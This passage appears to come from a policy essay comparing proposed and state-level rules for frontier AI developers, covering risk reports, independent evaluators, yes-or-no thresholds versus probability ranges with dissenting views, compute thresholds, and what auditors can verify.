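Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in June, written mainly for the US federal government. It would require large developers to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and automated research. At least every six months, they would also have to publish a report on the risk that remains after safeguards. Under the framework, readers who have only public information should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as they would if they knew everything the company knows. METR's experience in October suggests this would be difficult, at least for automated research.

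Every company would also need an independent evaluator, who would publish a review and say whether they disagreed with the company's rating of each danger. Evaluators could generally publish what they liked, except confidential information. To stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

This would show more of the range of beliefs than any of the state laws do, because readers would get at least two opinions on each danger. But each opinion could be a single word, and the opinions of the company's own staff would remain hidden. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also said that it planned to embed evaluators from several organisations. If they published separate estimates, readers would learn much more.

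The proposal could also recreate a pressure that Anthropic wanted to escape. In one version, a government agency could seek to block new releases if the company's own assessment found a "significant risk" of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The company would then have a strong reason to find that the risk was not significant. An independent evaluator offers some protection, because the agency could also act on the evaluator's finding.

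Anthropic has a commercial interest in the idea, since its rivals would have to produce the kind of report it already publishes. The idea may still be good, but other companies could reasonably object to a format designed around Anthropic's practice.

### Why a regulator might prefer a yes or no

One good reason for regulators to attach penalties to a clear threshold is that it is easier to enforce. Suppose a company's framework requires safeguards once a model completes a test attack. The attorney general of New York can compare the date of the first success with the date the safeguards started. If the framework instead requires safeguards when the chance of catastrophe is above 5 percent, and the company's estimate is 4 percent, the attorney general has to show that the estimate was dishonest or unreasonable.

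A clear rule also lets companies tell in advance whether they will break it. SB 53 applies this principle to its definitions of which models the law covers. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to those definitions and favour ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

The current definition is fairly simple. All three states cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so companies can easily tell which models are covered. But this threshold can miss important models. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If his count includes fine-tuning, as the legal one does, Anthropic could release those models without the reports that the state laws require. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations,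 a tenth as many.

The best argument for a common pass-fail capability test may be that it treats companies equally. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and identical safeguards, but one company's experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 3 percent and the other's put it at 8 percent. A law that blocks any release above 5 percent would stop only the second company, because its experts are more worried or more honest. Companies would soon learn to choose experts who give low estimates.

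The state laws don't achieve this equality either, since each company sets its own thresholds. These arguments also concern only what should trigger a penalty. A law could use a common threshold to decide when safeguards are compulsory, and separately require companies to report ranges and dissenting views. The company at 8 percent would then face no legal penalty for its estimate. It might still get bad publicity, so some companies would prefer to send the numbers to a regulator confidentially. The regulator could question a dissenting assessor before the release and apply its own standard of proof.

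### What an auditor could check

People sometimes assume that auditors can check a verdict but not a probability. In fact, they can check a good deal about both.

| What the auditor asks | A yes or no | A range with dissenting views |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its procedure? | It set the cut-off in advance and ran every test | It asked every assessor the same question before the release |
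| Does the public statement match the records? | The scores support the verdict | The range includes every answer, and the dissents are accurate |
| Is the arithmetic right? | Recalculate the scores and confidence intervals | Recalculate the combined estimate from its inputs |
| Was the judgement right? | Repeat the test, if it measures the ability well | Score forecasts about the next model. Nobody can score the chance of a catastrophe |

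For example, an auditor with the forms and follow-up notes from Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 could have caught the missing answer that the company counted as a no, without needing an opinion about the model.

A yes-or-no answer has the clearest advantage in the last row. For estimates of catastrophe, auditors can establish only that the company reported its experts' beliefs honestly and combined them correctly.

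A company could subject its estimates to this kind of scrutiny without a new law. Illinois will require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and auditors will check whether they do. If a company committed in its framework to recording each assessor's probabilities and publishing the full range, from 2028 auditors would have to check whether it did.
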